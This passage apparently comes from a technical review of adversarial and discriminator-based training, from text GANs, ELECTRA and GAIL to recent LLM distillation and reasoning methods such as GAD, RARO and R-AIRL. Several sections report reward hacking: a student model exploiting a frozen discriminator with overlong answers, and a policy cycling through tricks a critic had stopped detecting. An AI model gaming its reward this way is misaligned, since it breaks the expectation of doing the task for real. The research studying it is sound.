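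Caccia and colleagues therefore compared the models' quality at equal variety, by generating text from each at a range of temperatures and plotting quality against variety. They built their own GAN by combining improvements from several earlier papers, and tried 300 settings for it but only a sixth as many for the likelihood-trained model. On both the oracle task and news text, the likelihood-trained model produced better text at every level of variety than the GANs trained by reinforcement learning.

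One comparison on news text uses BLEU, which measures how many short phrases in the output also occur in real text, and self-BLEU, which measures how much generated sentences overlap with one another. With phrases of up to five words, LeakGAN had a BLEU of 0.27 and a self-BLEU of 0.51. The likelihood-trained model at a temperature of 0.8 had 0.32 and 0.41, so its output was both closer to real text and more varied. BLEU is a weak measure of quality because sentences can score well and still make little sense as a whole, but the ranking was the same on measures that use a separately trained language model.

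The variety of the GAN's output dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The best GANs also had long likelihood pretraining and the smallest learning rates, so they stayed close to the likelihood solution. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulties of GAN training. Their conclusion is convincing for the models and texts they tested, though it doesn't show that exposure bias is harmless.

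A later GAN, ScratchGAN, narrowed the gap without likelihood pretraining. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reports that the model scored slightly better than likelihood training on a version of FID adapted for text. Likelihood training still gave more varied samples and better consistency within short stretches of text, so the adversarial model had no general advantage.

### A discriminator that helps without a contest

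These experiments judged the text that a generator wrote. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, instead wanted a network whose features would help with other language tasks, such as answering questions. The usual method, BERT, hides about 15% of the words and trains a network to fill them in, so it learns directly from only a small share of each text. ELECTRA uses two networks:

1. Hide about 15% of the words, and let a small generator fill the gaps.
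2. Train a discriminator to judge, for every word in the result, whether it is the original.
3. Discard the generator, and train the discriminator further on the task of interest.

ELECTRA's generator trains by maximum likelihood, so its two networks do not compete. ELECTRA scored 85.1 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 82.2 for BERT with the same computation and network size.

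The earlier objection to discriminator features, that a perfect generator leaves the discriminator with nothing to learn, does not apply here. If the generator happens to restore the original word, ELECTRA counts that word as real. With a perfect generator, Clark and colleagues' formula for the optimal discriminator becomes

$$D = \frac{a + p}{a + 1}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the word in its context and $a \approx 5.7$ is the number of untouched words per hidden one. A word with $p = 0.9$ gets 0.985 and a word with $p = 0.01$ gets 0.85. The discriminator still has to learn which words fit.

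Clark and colleagues also tried an adversarial version, in which reinforcement learning rewards the generator for raising the discriminator's loss. Its features beat BERT's but were worse than those from the version with a likelihood-trained generator. Clark and colleagues attributed this to two problems with the adversarial generator. It filled gaps correctly only 58% of the time, compared with 65% for the likelihood-trained one, mainly because, they thought, reinforcement learning is inefficient when there are so many words to choose from. It also put most of its probability on a single word, so the discriminator trained on less varied mistakes.

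A stronger generator isn't always more useful, however. ELECTRA worked best with generators a quarter to a half the size of the discriminator, perhaps because a stronger generator makes the discriminator's task too hard. ELECTRA's gain came from the task of detecting replaced words, and the adversarial signal reduced that gain.

### Imitating an expert's states and actions

In robot control, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state. This is the equivalent of teacher forcing, and errors can compound in the same way. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) lets the learner practise in the environment without a reward or further help from the expert.

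GAIL compares how often the learner and the expert visit each combination of state and action. For a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for choosing actions, this is the occupancy measure

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

where the discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. Suppose a cloned driver copies the expert perfectly in the middle of the road but has never learned what to do at the edge. Its errors on the expert's states are zero. If a gust of wind carries it to the edge and it stays there, its occupancy measure differs from the expert's, and a discriminator can detect this.

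The method grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a cost function under which the expert does better than any other policy, and then trains a policy to minimise that cost. Ho and Ermon proved that the combined procedure amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure, with the details depending on how the cost function is regularised. Their choice of regulariser leads to a GAN objective:

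$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{expert}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

Here $D$ is the probability that a pair came from the learner, and $H$ is an entropy term that rewards varied actions. With an ideal discriminator, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, apart from the entropy term. Each round has three steps:

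1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its states and actions.
2. Update the discriminator to separate these from the expert's.
3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning with $\log D(s,a)$ as the cost, limiting how far the policy can change at once.

The table gives the average reward in simulated control tasks. Each demonstration contained about 50 state–action pairs.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
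|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

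With four demonstrations, GAIL matched the expert on HalfCheetah and Hopper, while cloning learned almost nothing useful. With 25, cloning largely caught up on Hopper. On Reacher, where a simulated arm moves to a target, cloning was better with both 4 and 18 demonstrations. The entropy term improved GAIL's Reacher score with four demonstrations to −32.4, still well below cloning's. The exact scores on the larger tasks should be read with some caution, because Ho and Ermon averaged over several training runs only on Reacher and three simple tasks. On Walker, for example, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but only 1,599 with 25.

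GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. For HalfCheetah, it used 25 million state–action pairs from its own practice, compared with about 200 from the expert in the smallest dataset. Ho and Ermon note that the experts had needed about as much practice to learn from the true reward. On a physical robot, so much practice could be slow or dangerous.

### Quadratic and linear error bounds

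Error bounds offer an explanation for GAIL's advantage. With a discount $\gamma$, the effective length of a task, its horizon, is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves that behavioural cloning falls short of the expert's total reward by at most

$$\frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim expert}\big[TV(\pi, \pi_{expert})\big]$$

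where $R_{max}$ is the largest reward per step and $TV$ is the total variation distance between the two policies' choices in a state. The square of the horizon appears for the same reason as in the example with the car. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) proves a similar bound in terms of the KL divergence, and concludes that the quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

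For adversarial imitation, a linear bound follows from the occupancy measure. Let $d_\pi = (1-\gamma)\rho_\pi$, which sums to 1. A policy's total reward is then the average of the reward under $d_\pi$, multiplied by the horizon. If the rewards lie between $-R_{max}$ and $R_{max}$, two policies can differ by at most

$$\frac{2R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\,TV(d_\pi, d_{expert}) \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{JSD(d_\pi \,\|\, d_{expert})}$$

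The horizon appears only once, because $d_\pi$ already includes the states that the learner reaches after its own mistakes.

The two bounds start from different quantities, so they don't prove that GAIL is better. Researchers can measure cloning's error on the expert's states, but GAIL's bound requires the learner's behaviour to diverge little from the expert's on the states the learner itself reaches, which takes practice in the environment and a good discriminator. A discriminator of limited size may also miss differences between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, as it can with real and generated images.

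### Cloning without the quadratic penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic penalty is often avoidable without a discriminator or any practice. The training loss is the log loss, which language models already use. Let $n$ be the number of demonstrations, $R$ the largest possible total reward and $N$ the number of policies the learner can choose from. If the expert is deterministic and is one of those $N$ policies, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the cloned policy loses at most

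$$8R\,\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the task doesn't appear. The proof counts whole demonstrations instead of single steps:

1. If the learner agrees with the expert throughout a run, it earns the same reward. Its expected loss is therefore at most $R$ times the probability of at least one disagreement.
2. Until the first disagreement, both follow the same path. The probability is therefore the same on the expert's runs as on the learner's own.
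3. Training with log loss is maximum likelihood estimation over whole runs, and its error shrinks in proportion to $\log N/n$ whatever their length.

The car's loss quadrupled because its chance of a mistake per step stayed at one in a thousand as the drive became longer. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance of a mistake per drive. If one drive in ten contains a mistake, the car loses on average at most 10 points over 100 steps and 20 points over 200. The older bounds still hold for a given error per step, but longer demonstrations also contain more training data, which can reduce that error.

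Foster and colleagues varied episode length from 50 to 500 steps in a simulated walker and an Atari game, scaling the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same. As episodes got longer, the learner's shortfall did not grow on the walker and shrank slightly on the game. Squared error did about as well as log loss on the walker, so that test doesn't show that log loss was necessary. In theory, the advantage of log loss is that the bound on the shortfall stays independent of episode length even when optimisation is slightly imperfect.

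### The assumptions that separate the results

The horizon's effect depends on how rewards add up and on whether the policy uses the same parameters at every step. For a deterministic expert, the losses grow as follows, where $H$ is the number of steps and $N_1$ is the largest number of rules available at any one step.

| Policy | Total reward at most $R$ | Reward of up to 1 at each step |
|---|---|---|
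| Same parameters at every step | $R\log N/n$ | $H\log N/n$ |
| Separate parameters for each step | $HR\log N_1/n$ | $H^2\log N_1/n$ |

The penalty is quadratic again in the bottom right cell, where the learner must learn a separate rule for each step. For networks that share parameters, as most practical ones do, Foster and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on growth proportional to $H/n$ across all problems with rewards at each step, even if it knows how the environment works and can ask the expert for advice. Practice with a discriminator therefore can't remove the linear dependence on $H$ in general.

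The expert must also be among the policies that the learner can represent. If the best available policy still errs on a small share of steps, the horizon can again multiply that error. When the expert's choices are partly random and rewards come at each step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $H^2$ for any algorithm, though it grows only linearly if no single action changes the outcome much.

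This is consistent with GAIL's results with four demonstrations. The new bound removes the horizon but keeps $\log N$, which is large for a neural network, so it guarantees almost nothing at $n = 4$. GAIL also learns about the environment by practising in it, which cloning does not do. A newer analysis, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), also removes the horizon, and the number of demonstrations in its bound depends on the complexity of the possible reward functions instead of the policies. A discriminator may therefore reduce the number of demonstrations needed when good behaviour is easier to recognise than to copy.

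Text meets only some of these assumptions. A transformer shares its parameters across positions, but a model has to treat people's word choices as random, and no model represents them exactly. Foster and colleagues also trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, and there the shortfall did grow with length. They attributed this to the task, since longer sequences needed a more complex expert. But practice is much easier with text than with robots, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen word. A language model can therefore practise without a simulator, and later adversarial methods for large language models rely on this.

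## What does a discriminator add when large language models learn from demonstrations?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to assign high probability to example answers, and is the text equivalent of behavioural cloning. Since late 2025, several research groups have added a discriminator to models that already write fluently. The discriminator compares the model's answers with the examples, and its score is used as a reward for reinforcement learning. This has worked much better than the early text GANs did. On puzzles and mathematics problems whose examples contain answers but no reasoning, it has raised accuracy well above that of fine-tuning. In ordinary chat, it gains only one or two points when other AI models grade the answers, and a simpler method without a discriminator scores about as well.

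### A student that learns from a teacher's text

Developers often train a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. This is called distillation. If the teacher is proprietary, developers can read its answers but not the probabilities behind them, so they usually fine-tune the student on the answers.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), in which the student is the generator. The discriminator $D$ starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a single score for a question $x$ and an answer $y$. It trains on pairs of answers to the same question:

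$$L_D = -\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_{teacher}) - D(x,y_{student})\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when both answers get the same score and 0.13 when the teacher's answer scores two points higher. Training has five steps:

1. Warm up both networks with one pass through the data. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, and train the discriminator on pairs of teacher and student answers.
2. Let the student write eight answers to a question, and score each with the discriminator.
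3. Subtract the average score of the eight from each score, and divide by their standard deviation. Make answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.
4. Train the discriminator on eight pairs, each combining the teacher's answer with one of the student's.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for two more passes through the data.

Steps 2 and 3 use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so only their order and relative spacing affect the student. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. A follow-up, *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), treats this rescaling as a bottleneck and recalibrates the scores within each group.

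As with image GANs, the two networks have to stay balanced. A student with 7 billion parameters (7B) scored 50.8 on the main test when both networks were warmed up first. Without the student's warm-up it scored 49.7, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a discriminator that could tell the answers apart too easily. Without the discriminator's warm-up it scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from fine-tuning alone. A discriminator twice the student's size lowered the score to 50.5. The pairwise loss also helped. A 3B student scored 48.9 with it, 47.9 with the usual GAN loss, which judges each answer separately, and 47.5 with fine-tuning alone.

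### Small gains in chat, according to AI judges

The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The students trained on about 200,000 questions from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Three other question sets, Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna, tested how well the students generalised to a different distribution of questions.

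GPT-4o, the judge, wrote its own answer to each question, then rated that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The reported score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings' sum, so 50 means the ratings are equal. The right half of the table shows averages over the three other sets.

| Student | LMSYS: before | Fine-tuning | GAD | Other sets: before | Fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
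| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

On unfamiliar questions, fine-tuning hardly helped the Qwen students and sometimes lowered their scores. The 14B student scored 49.1 on Dolly before training, 48.2 after fine-tuning and 50.4 after GAD. If GPT-4o always rated its own answer 8, the last two scores would mean the student's average ratings were about 7.4 and 8.1.

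Ye and colleagues found that the fine-tuned 14B student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, yet scored lower. They concluded that fine-tuning copies local wording. In a toy experiment like the one by Theis and colleagues, fine-tuning spread the student's single bell curve over all the teacher's peaks, while GAD concentrated it on peaks the student could reach. A small model may likewise do better if it learns part of the teacher's behaviour well instead of imitating all of it poorly.

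However, the 14B GAD student scored higher than its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, which scored 51.7 on LMSYS and averaged 49.8 on the other sets. The student beat both figures. A perfect imitation would have scored the same as the teacher, so the scores reflect more than imitation. Length may be part of the reason the student did better. On Dolly, the teacher's answers averaged 149 tokens (words or parts of words), the fine-tuned 14B student's 151 and the GAD student's 263. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, which may favour longer answers. The difference in length also shows that GAD did not match the teacher's distribution, even in a feature that a discriminator can easily detect.

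Another weakness is how Ye and colleagues chose which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to report. They saved one every 50 steps and, among those whose answers had an acceptable length, reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score. They don't mention using a separate set of questions to choose it. They used the same rule for fine-tuning, but picking the highest score helps a method more when its scores fluctuate more during training.

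People also compared answers from three of the students. In almost every comparison, they preferred GAD in over half of the cases and the alternative in under 30%. This is good evidence that the improvement is not limited to GPT-4o's judgements, though people may also prefer longer answers.

### When the discriminator stops learning

Reward hacking means raising a learned reward without improving the quality it was meant to measure. It is a common problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers usually train a reward model once and then freeze it.

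To test a frozen discriminator, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a student for one pass, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes, and then used that discriminator as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When the discriminator kept training, they saw no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps. A likely reason is that the frozen discriminator had never trained on such long answers, so its scores for them were unreliable. A discriminator that keeps training gets examples of each new way the student exploits the reward and can learn to score them lower.

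A discriminator that trains only on the latest answers can still lose the ability to detect earlier faults. SimGAN addressed this problem with a history buffer, and *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar one to GAD. The buffer holds the 4,096 most recent pairs of teacher and student answers and supplies half of each discriminator batch. The student still trains only on its newest answers.

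Their analysis starts from the density ratio. If the discriminator's negative examples come from a distribution $q$ and the teacher's answers from $\tau$, the optimal score under the pairwise loss is

$$D^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for all answers to a question. The choice of negatives therefore determines the reward. In the paper's example, there are two possible answers, A and B:

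| | A | B | Reward gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Current student | 0.2 | 0.8 | $\log 16 \approx 2.77$ |
| Stored answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Half current, half stored | 0.35 | 0.65 | $\log 7.43 \approx 2.01$ |

A is better under both sets of negatives, but the stored answers make the reward less sensitive to temporary swings in the student's behaviour. In this example, GRPO would cancel the change, because its scaling removes differences in the size of a single gap. With three or more kinds of answer, the stored pairs can change the relative spacing of the rewards, which affects training.

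Stored answers can also bias the reward. Suppose the student now matches the teacher exactly, with probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for the other answer, while the stored answers are still evenly split. With fresh negatives alone, both answers would get the same reward, but the mixture gives A a reward about 0.77 higher and pushes the student's probability of A past 0.8. Ma and colleagues prove that stored pairs make the reward more accurate if they reduce its variance by more than they add in squared bias, but they assume this condition holds. Their pool covers only about 16 training steps, which should keep the bias small.

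They trained two students on the same GPT-5-Chat answers that Ye and colleagues used, but used three open models as judges instead of GPT-4o. The table shows averages over the four question sets.

| Judge | Student | Before | Fine-tuning | GAD | Persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen 7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen 7B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
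| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen 7B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 8B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 8B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama 8B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Persistent negatives beat GAD by 1 to 2 points on average, and did so for both students with every judge and question set. These 24 comparisons are not independent, because they share the same questions and reference answers. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers also varied less than with GAD, and fell below chance once instead of six times.

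The table also provides an outside check on GAD. With the Llama student, GAD still scores 1.1 to 2.4 points higher than fine-tuning. With the Qwen student, the result depends on the judge. Gemma scored GAD 1.9 points higher, but Qwen3.5 scored it only 0.1 points higher and rated fine-tuning better on two of the four question sets. GPT-4o had scored GAD over 1.6 points higher for the same kind of student.

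### A critic that can declare a tie

In chat distillation, the examples show everything the student has to write. Mathematics examples that contain only final answers leave out the steps a model usually needs to work through first, so fine-tuning on them teaches the model to answer at once. Maximum likelihood could in principle train the reasoning as well, but this would require summing the probability of the answer over every possible line of reasoning, which is intractable.

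Reinforcement learning avoids the sum. The model writes reasoning and an answer, and training makes that reasoning more or less likely depending on the answer's reward. The reward usually comes from a verifier, a program that checks whether the answer is correct. Many tasks, such as essay writing, have no verifier.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces the verifier with a critic. In its method, RARO, one language model plays both policy and critic. The policy answers a question. The critic receives that answer and an expert's answer without being told which is which, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie.

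| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

If the critic can identify the expert's answer with probability $p$, picking one gives it an average reward of $p$, so declaring a tie gives it a higher reward whenever $p$ is below 0.55. The tie option matters most when the policy does well, because a critic facing two equally good answers would otherwise have to guess, and the policy would receive 0 or 1 with equal probability. When the critic declares a tie, the policy always receives 0.6.

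Cai and colleagues used three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four whole numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. DeepMath is a varied collection of mathematics problems. For poetry, the expert answers were published poems, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt to match each one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Countdown and DeepMath, and the percentage of comparisons won against the published poem for poetry. The likelihood reward, another way to avoid a verifier, rewards reasoning that makes the model assign a higher probability to the expert's answer.

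| Task | Model | Fine-tuning | Likelihood reward | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 40.7 | 2.2 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath | 3B | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath | 7B | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 1.5B | 2.3 | 0.0 | 7.8 | – |
| Poetry | 3B | 2.3 | 0.4 | 17.2 | – |
| Poetry | 7B | 5.9 | 3.9 | 25.0 | – |

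On Countdown, RARO came within about 3 points of training with a verifier. The model learned to search by trying one combination after another and noting whether each result was too high or too low. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) = 24 on the twentieth attempt. The model's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens for reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7% regardless of the limit.

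The gap to the verifier was larger on DeepMath, at 7 to 10 points. Checking a Countdown answer takes a line of arithmetic, but checking a DeepMath answer can be as hard as solving the problem. However, the critic can compare the policy's answer with the expert's. If the two agree, a tie is the natural verdict, so the critic partly acts as a verifier on problems with a single right answer.

The poetry results come from 256 test prompts and a single AI judge, GPT-5. They are also less stable, as the rewards of both roles and the quality of the poems oscillated during training, although quality rose overall.

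Cai and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on DeepMath with the 1.5B model:

| Version | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 |
| Separate models for critic and policy | 39.4 |
| No ties | 38.6 |
| Critic judges each answer alone | 36.9 |
| Critic doesn't reason before its verdict | 35.9 |
| No store of earlier answers | 35.4 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the two smallest drops could be chance. The larger drops had visible causes. A critic that didn't reason output a tie every time, which left the policy with nothing to learn from. Without stored answers, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic had stopped detecting, and after about 300 steps the critic's reward swung widely until this critic also output only ties. Updating the discriminator is therefore not enough on its own to prevent reward hacking.

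Each RARO training step took 15% longer than a step with a verifier on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic has to learn the task before its feedback is useful.

### Style or correct reasoning?

A discriminator that learns only whether an answer came from the expert or the model can succeed by recognising the expert's style. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this. Their method, R-AIRL, uses examples that include the expert's reasoning, and it sorts the discriminator's training texts differently:

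- The positive examples are the expert's texts and any of the model's own that reach the same final answer as the expert.
- The negative examples are the model's texts that reach a different answer, and copies of the expert's texts with deliberate errors, such as an altered number.

Both groups now contain both styles. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 3B model reached 31% accuracy when trained without the answer comparison and 56% with it. The deliberate errors barely changed accuracy, but they made the reward depend less on style, reducing its correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11. The correlation between the reward and correctness was 0.18 without either change, 0.47 with the answer comparison and 0.54 with both.

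The main experiments covered nine combinations of model and dataset. MMLU-Pro has questions from many academic subjects, and MedReason has medical exam questions. Fanconi and colleagues scored the reasoning at its last token, at every 15th token or at every token. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column shows results for ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

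| Dataset | Model | Fine-tuning | Last token | Every 15th | Every token | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
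| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3 4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The best of the three versions beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases. Choosing the best version after the test biases the comparison in the method's favour, but the version that scores only the last token also beat fine-tuning in seven cases. The gains on GSM8K were about 14 to 16 points, while those on the other datasets were mostly within the margin of error. The version that scores every token was the least stable. In some runs the learned reward rose without a lasting gain in accuracy, which is a sign of reward hacking.

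R-AIRL partly depends on the kind of check a verifier makes. For questions with a short final answer, it compares the model's answer with the expert's, as a verifier would. Rewarding correct answers directly beat every version of R-AIRL in all nine cases. For tasks such as essays, where good answers all differ, the comparison would label nearly all the model's texts as negatives.

The learned reward also has uses that a plain verifier doesn't. When Fanconi and colleagues generated 16 answers per question and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy improved in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 points. The reward can also help locate mistakes. When the researchers inserted one error into a correct solution, the Llama model's sharpest drop in reward was within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with 12% by chance.

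Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, returned to labelling by source and got much better results. In their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), a separate language model acts as the judge. It reads one final answer at a time, without the reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set. This probability is the reward, except that badly formatted output scores zero. On three tasks with exact answers (multiplying four-digit numbers, writing code for a puzzle like Countdown, and deriving chemical formulas), RAL matched training with a verifier when the judge was capable enough and training lasted long enough. On the code task, training with a 32B judge did better than training with the verifier after 4,000 steps.

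The two findings are compatible. A number or a formula leaves little room for style, so the discriminator has to learn something about correctness to tell the model's answers from the demonstrations. R-AIRL's discriminator reads whole chains of reasoning, which differ in style from the first word. Bou and colleagues also propose that style matters less over time. The model would soon match the easy features and the discriminator would then have to find deeper ones, but GAD's long answers show that this doesn't always happen.

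RAL's results differ from earlier ones on how to design the discriminator. Larger discriminators helped RAL but not GAD, and RAL's discriminator works well without comparing two answers or reasoning first, both of which seemed essential in RARO. RAL skips discriminator updates when the discriminator becomes too accurate, which may be why a large one doesn't overwhelm the generator. RAL's reward is also a continuous probability, so it can distinguish between two answers even when a discriminator limited to three verdicts would rate both as ties.

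RAL also learned to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals when given their titles. Scientists and AI judges found its abstracts harder to distinguish from real ones than abstracts written by leading language models. RAL is trained to produce text that is hard to distinguish from real examples, so this result shows that the method works as intended, but not that the proposals would make good research.

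If a verifier exists, training can combine it with a discriminator. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a verifier to reward correctness and a discriminator to reward closeness to human demonstrations.

All these comparisons depend partly on information that a developer without a verifier would lack. Cai and colleagues and Fanconi and colleagues chose their checkpoints by accuracy on validation questions, and Bou and colleagues reported the best accuracy each model reached on the held-out test set. These studies used a discriminator in place of a verifier during training, but still relied on verified answers to decide when to stop. Tuning domain adaptation with target labels has the same problem.

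### Is it the contest or the practice?

Ye and colleagues attributed GAD's better generalisation to reinforcement learning, which they say generalises better than fine-tuning. If so, the gains might come from on-policy training, in which the student learns from its own current answers, and any reasonable reward might work as well as a discriminator trained against the student.

The student also practised on its own answers in the frozen-discriminator experiment, but the poor reward led to reward hacking, so practice alone is not sufficient. However, the experiment doesn't show that the reward must come from a discriminator trained against the student. A verifier is also fixed, and it works better than a discriminator in most of the tests above.

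*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards using the same student, training questions and GRPO settings. The student was Qwen3-4B, the teacher was GPT-5.2, and the test was AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students.

| Reward for the student's answers | Accuracy on AIME 2024, % |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.2 |
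| GAD's discriminator | 27.5 |
| Written feedback scores from the teacher (OVD) | 61.6 |
| Direct scores from the teacher | 62.5 |
| Teacher's checklist (ROPD) | 65.0 |

For the checklist, the teacher compares several of its own answers with the student's, writes a list of criteria, and checks each student answer against them. The student practised equally in every case, so the large differences come from the reward. GAD's discriminator, which starts as a copy of the student, may be unable to check difficult mathematics, or may distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's too easily to give a useful signal. The other methods also get more information, because they query the teacher about the student's answers throughout training, while GAD reuses a fixed set of teacher answers. On the science, medicine and instruction-following tests, no method changed the scores by more than 2 points.

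Hong and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that resembling the teacher is a good goal in mathematics. They took an open teacher, whose probabilities they could read, and checked whether it gave students' correct answers higher probability than their wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the teacher scored 0.35, so it tended to favour wrong answers. The checklist scored 0.90. An ideal discriminator would do better than the teacher's probability alone, because it divides that probability by the student's, but it still measures resemblance, not correctness.

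Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, removed both the contest and the practice. Before training, the original student answers each question once. After a warm-up by fine-tuning, SODA trains the student to prefer the teacher's answer $y^+$ to this old answer of its own, $y^-$:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{q(y^+\mid x)}{q_w(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{q(y^-\mid x)}{q_w(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

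Here $q$ is the student in training, $q_w$ is the student after the warm-up, and $\beta$ controls how far $q$ may move from it. This technique is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The loss has the same form as GAD's discriminator loss, with the student's probabilities in place of the discriminator's score.

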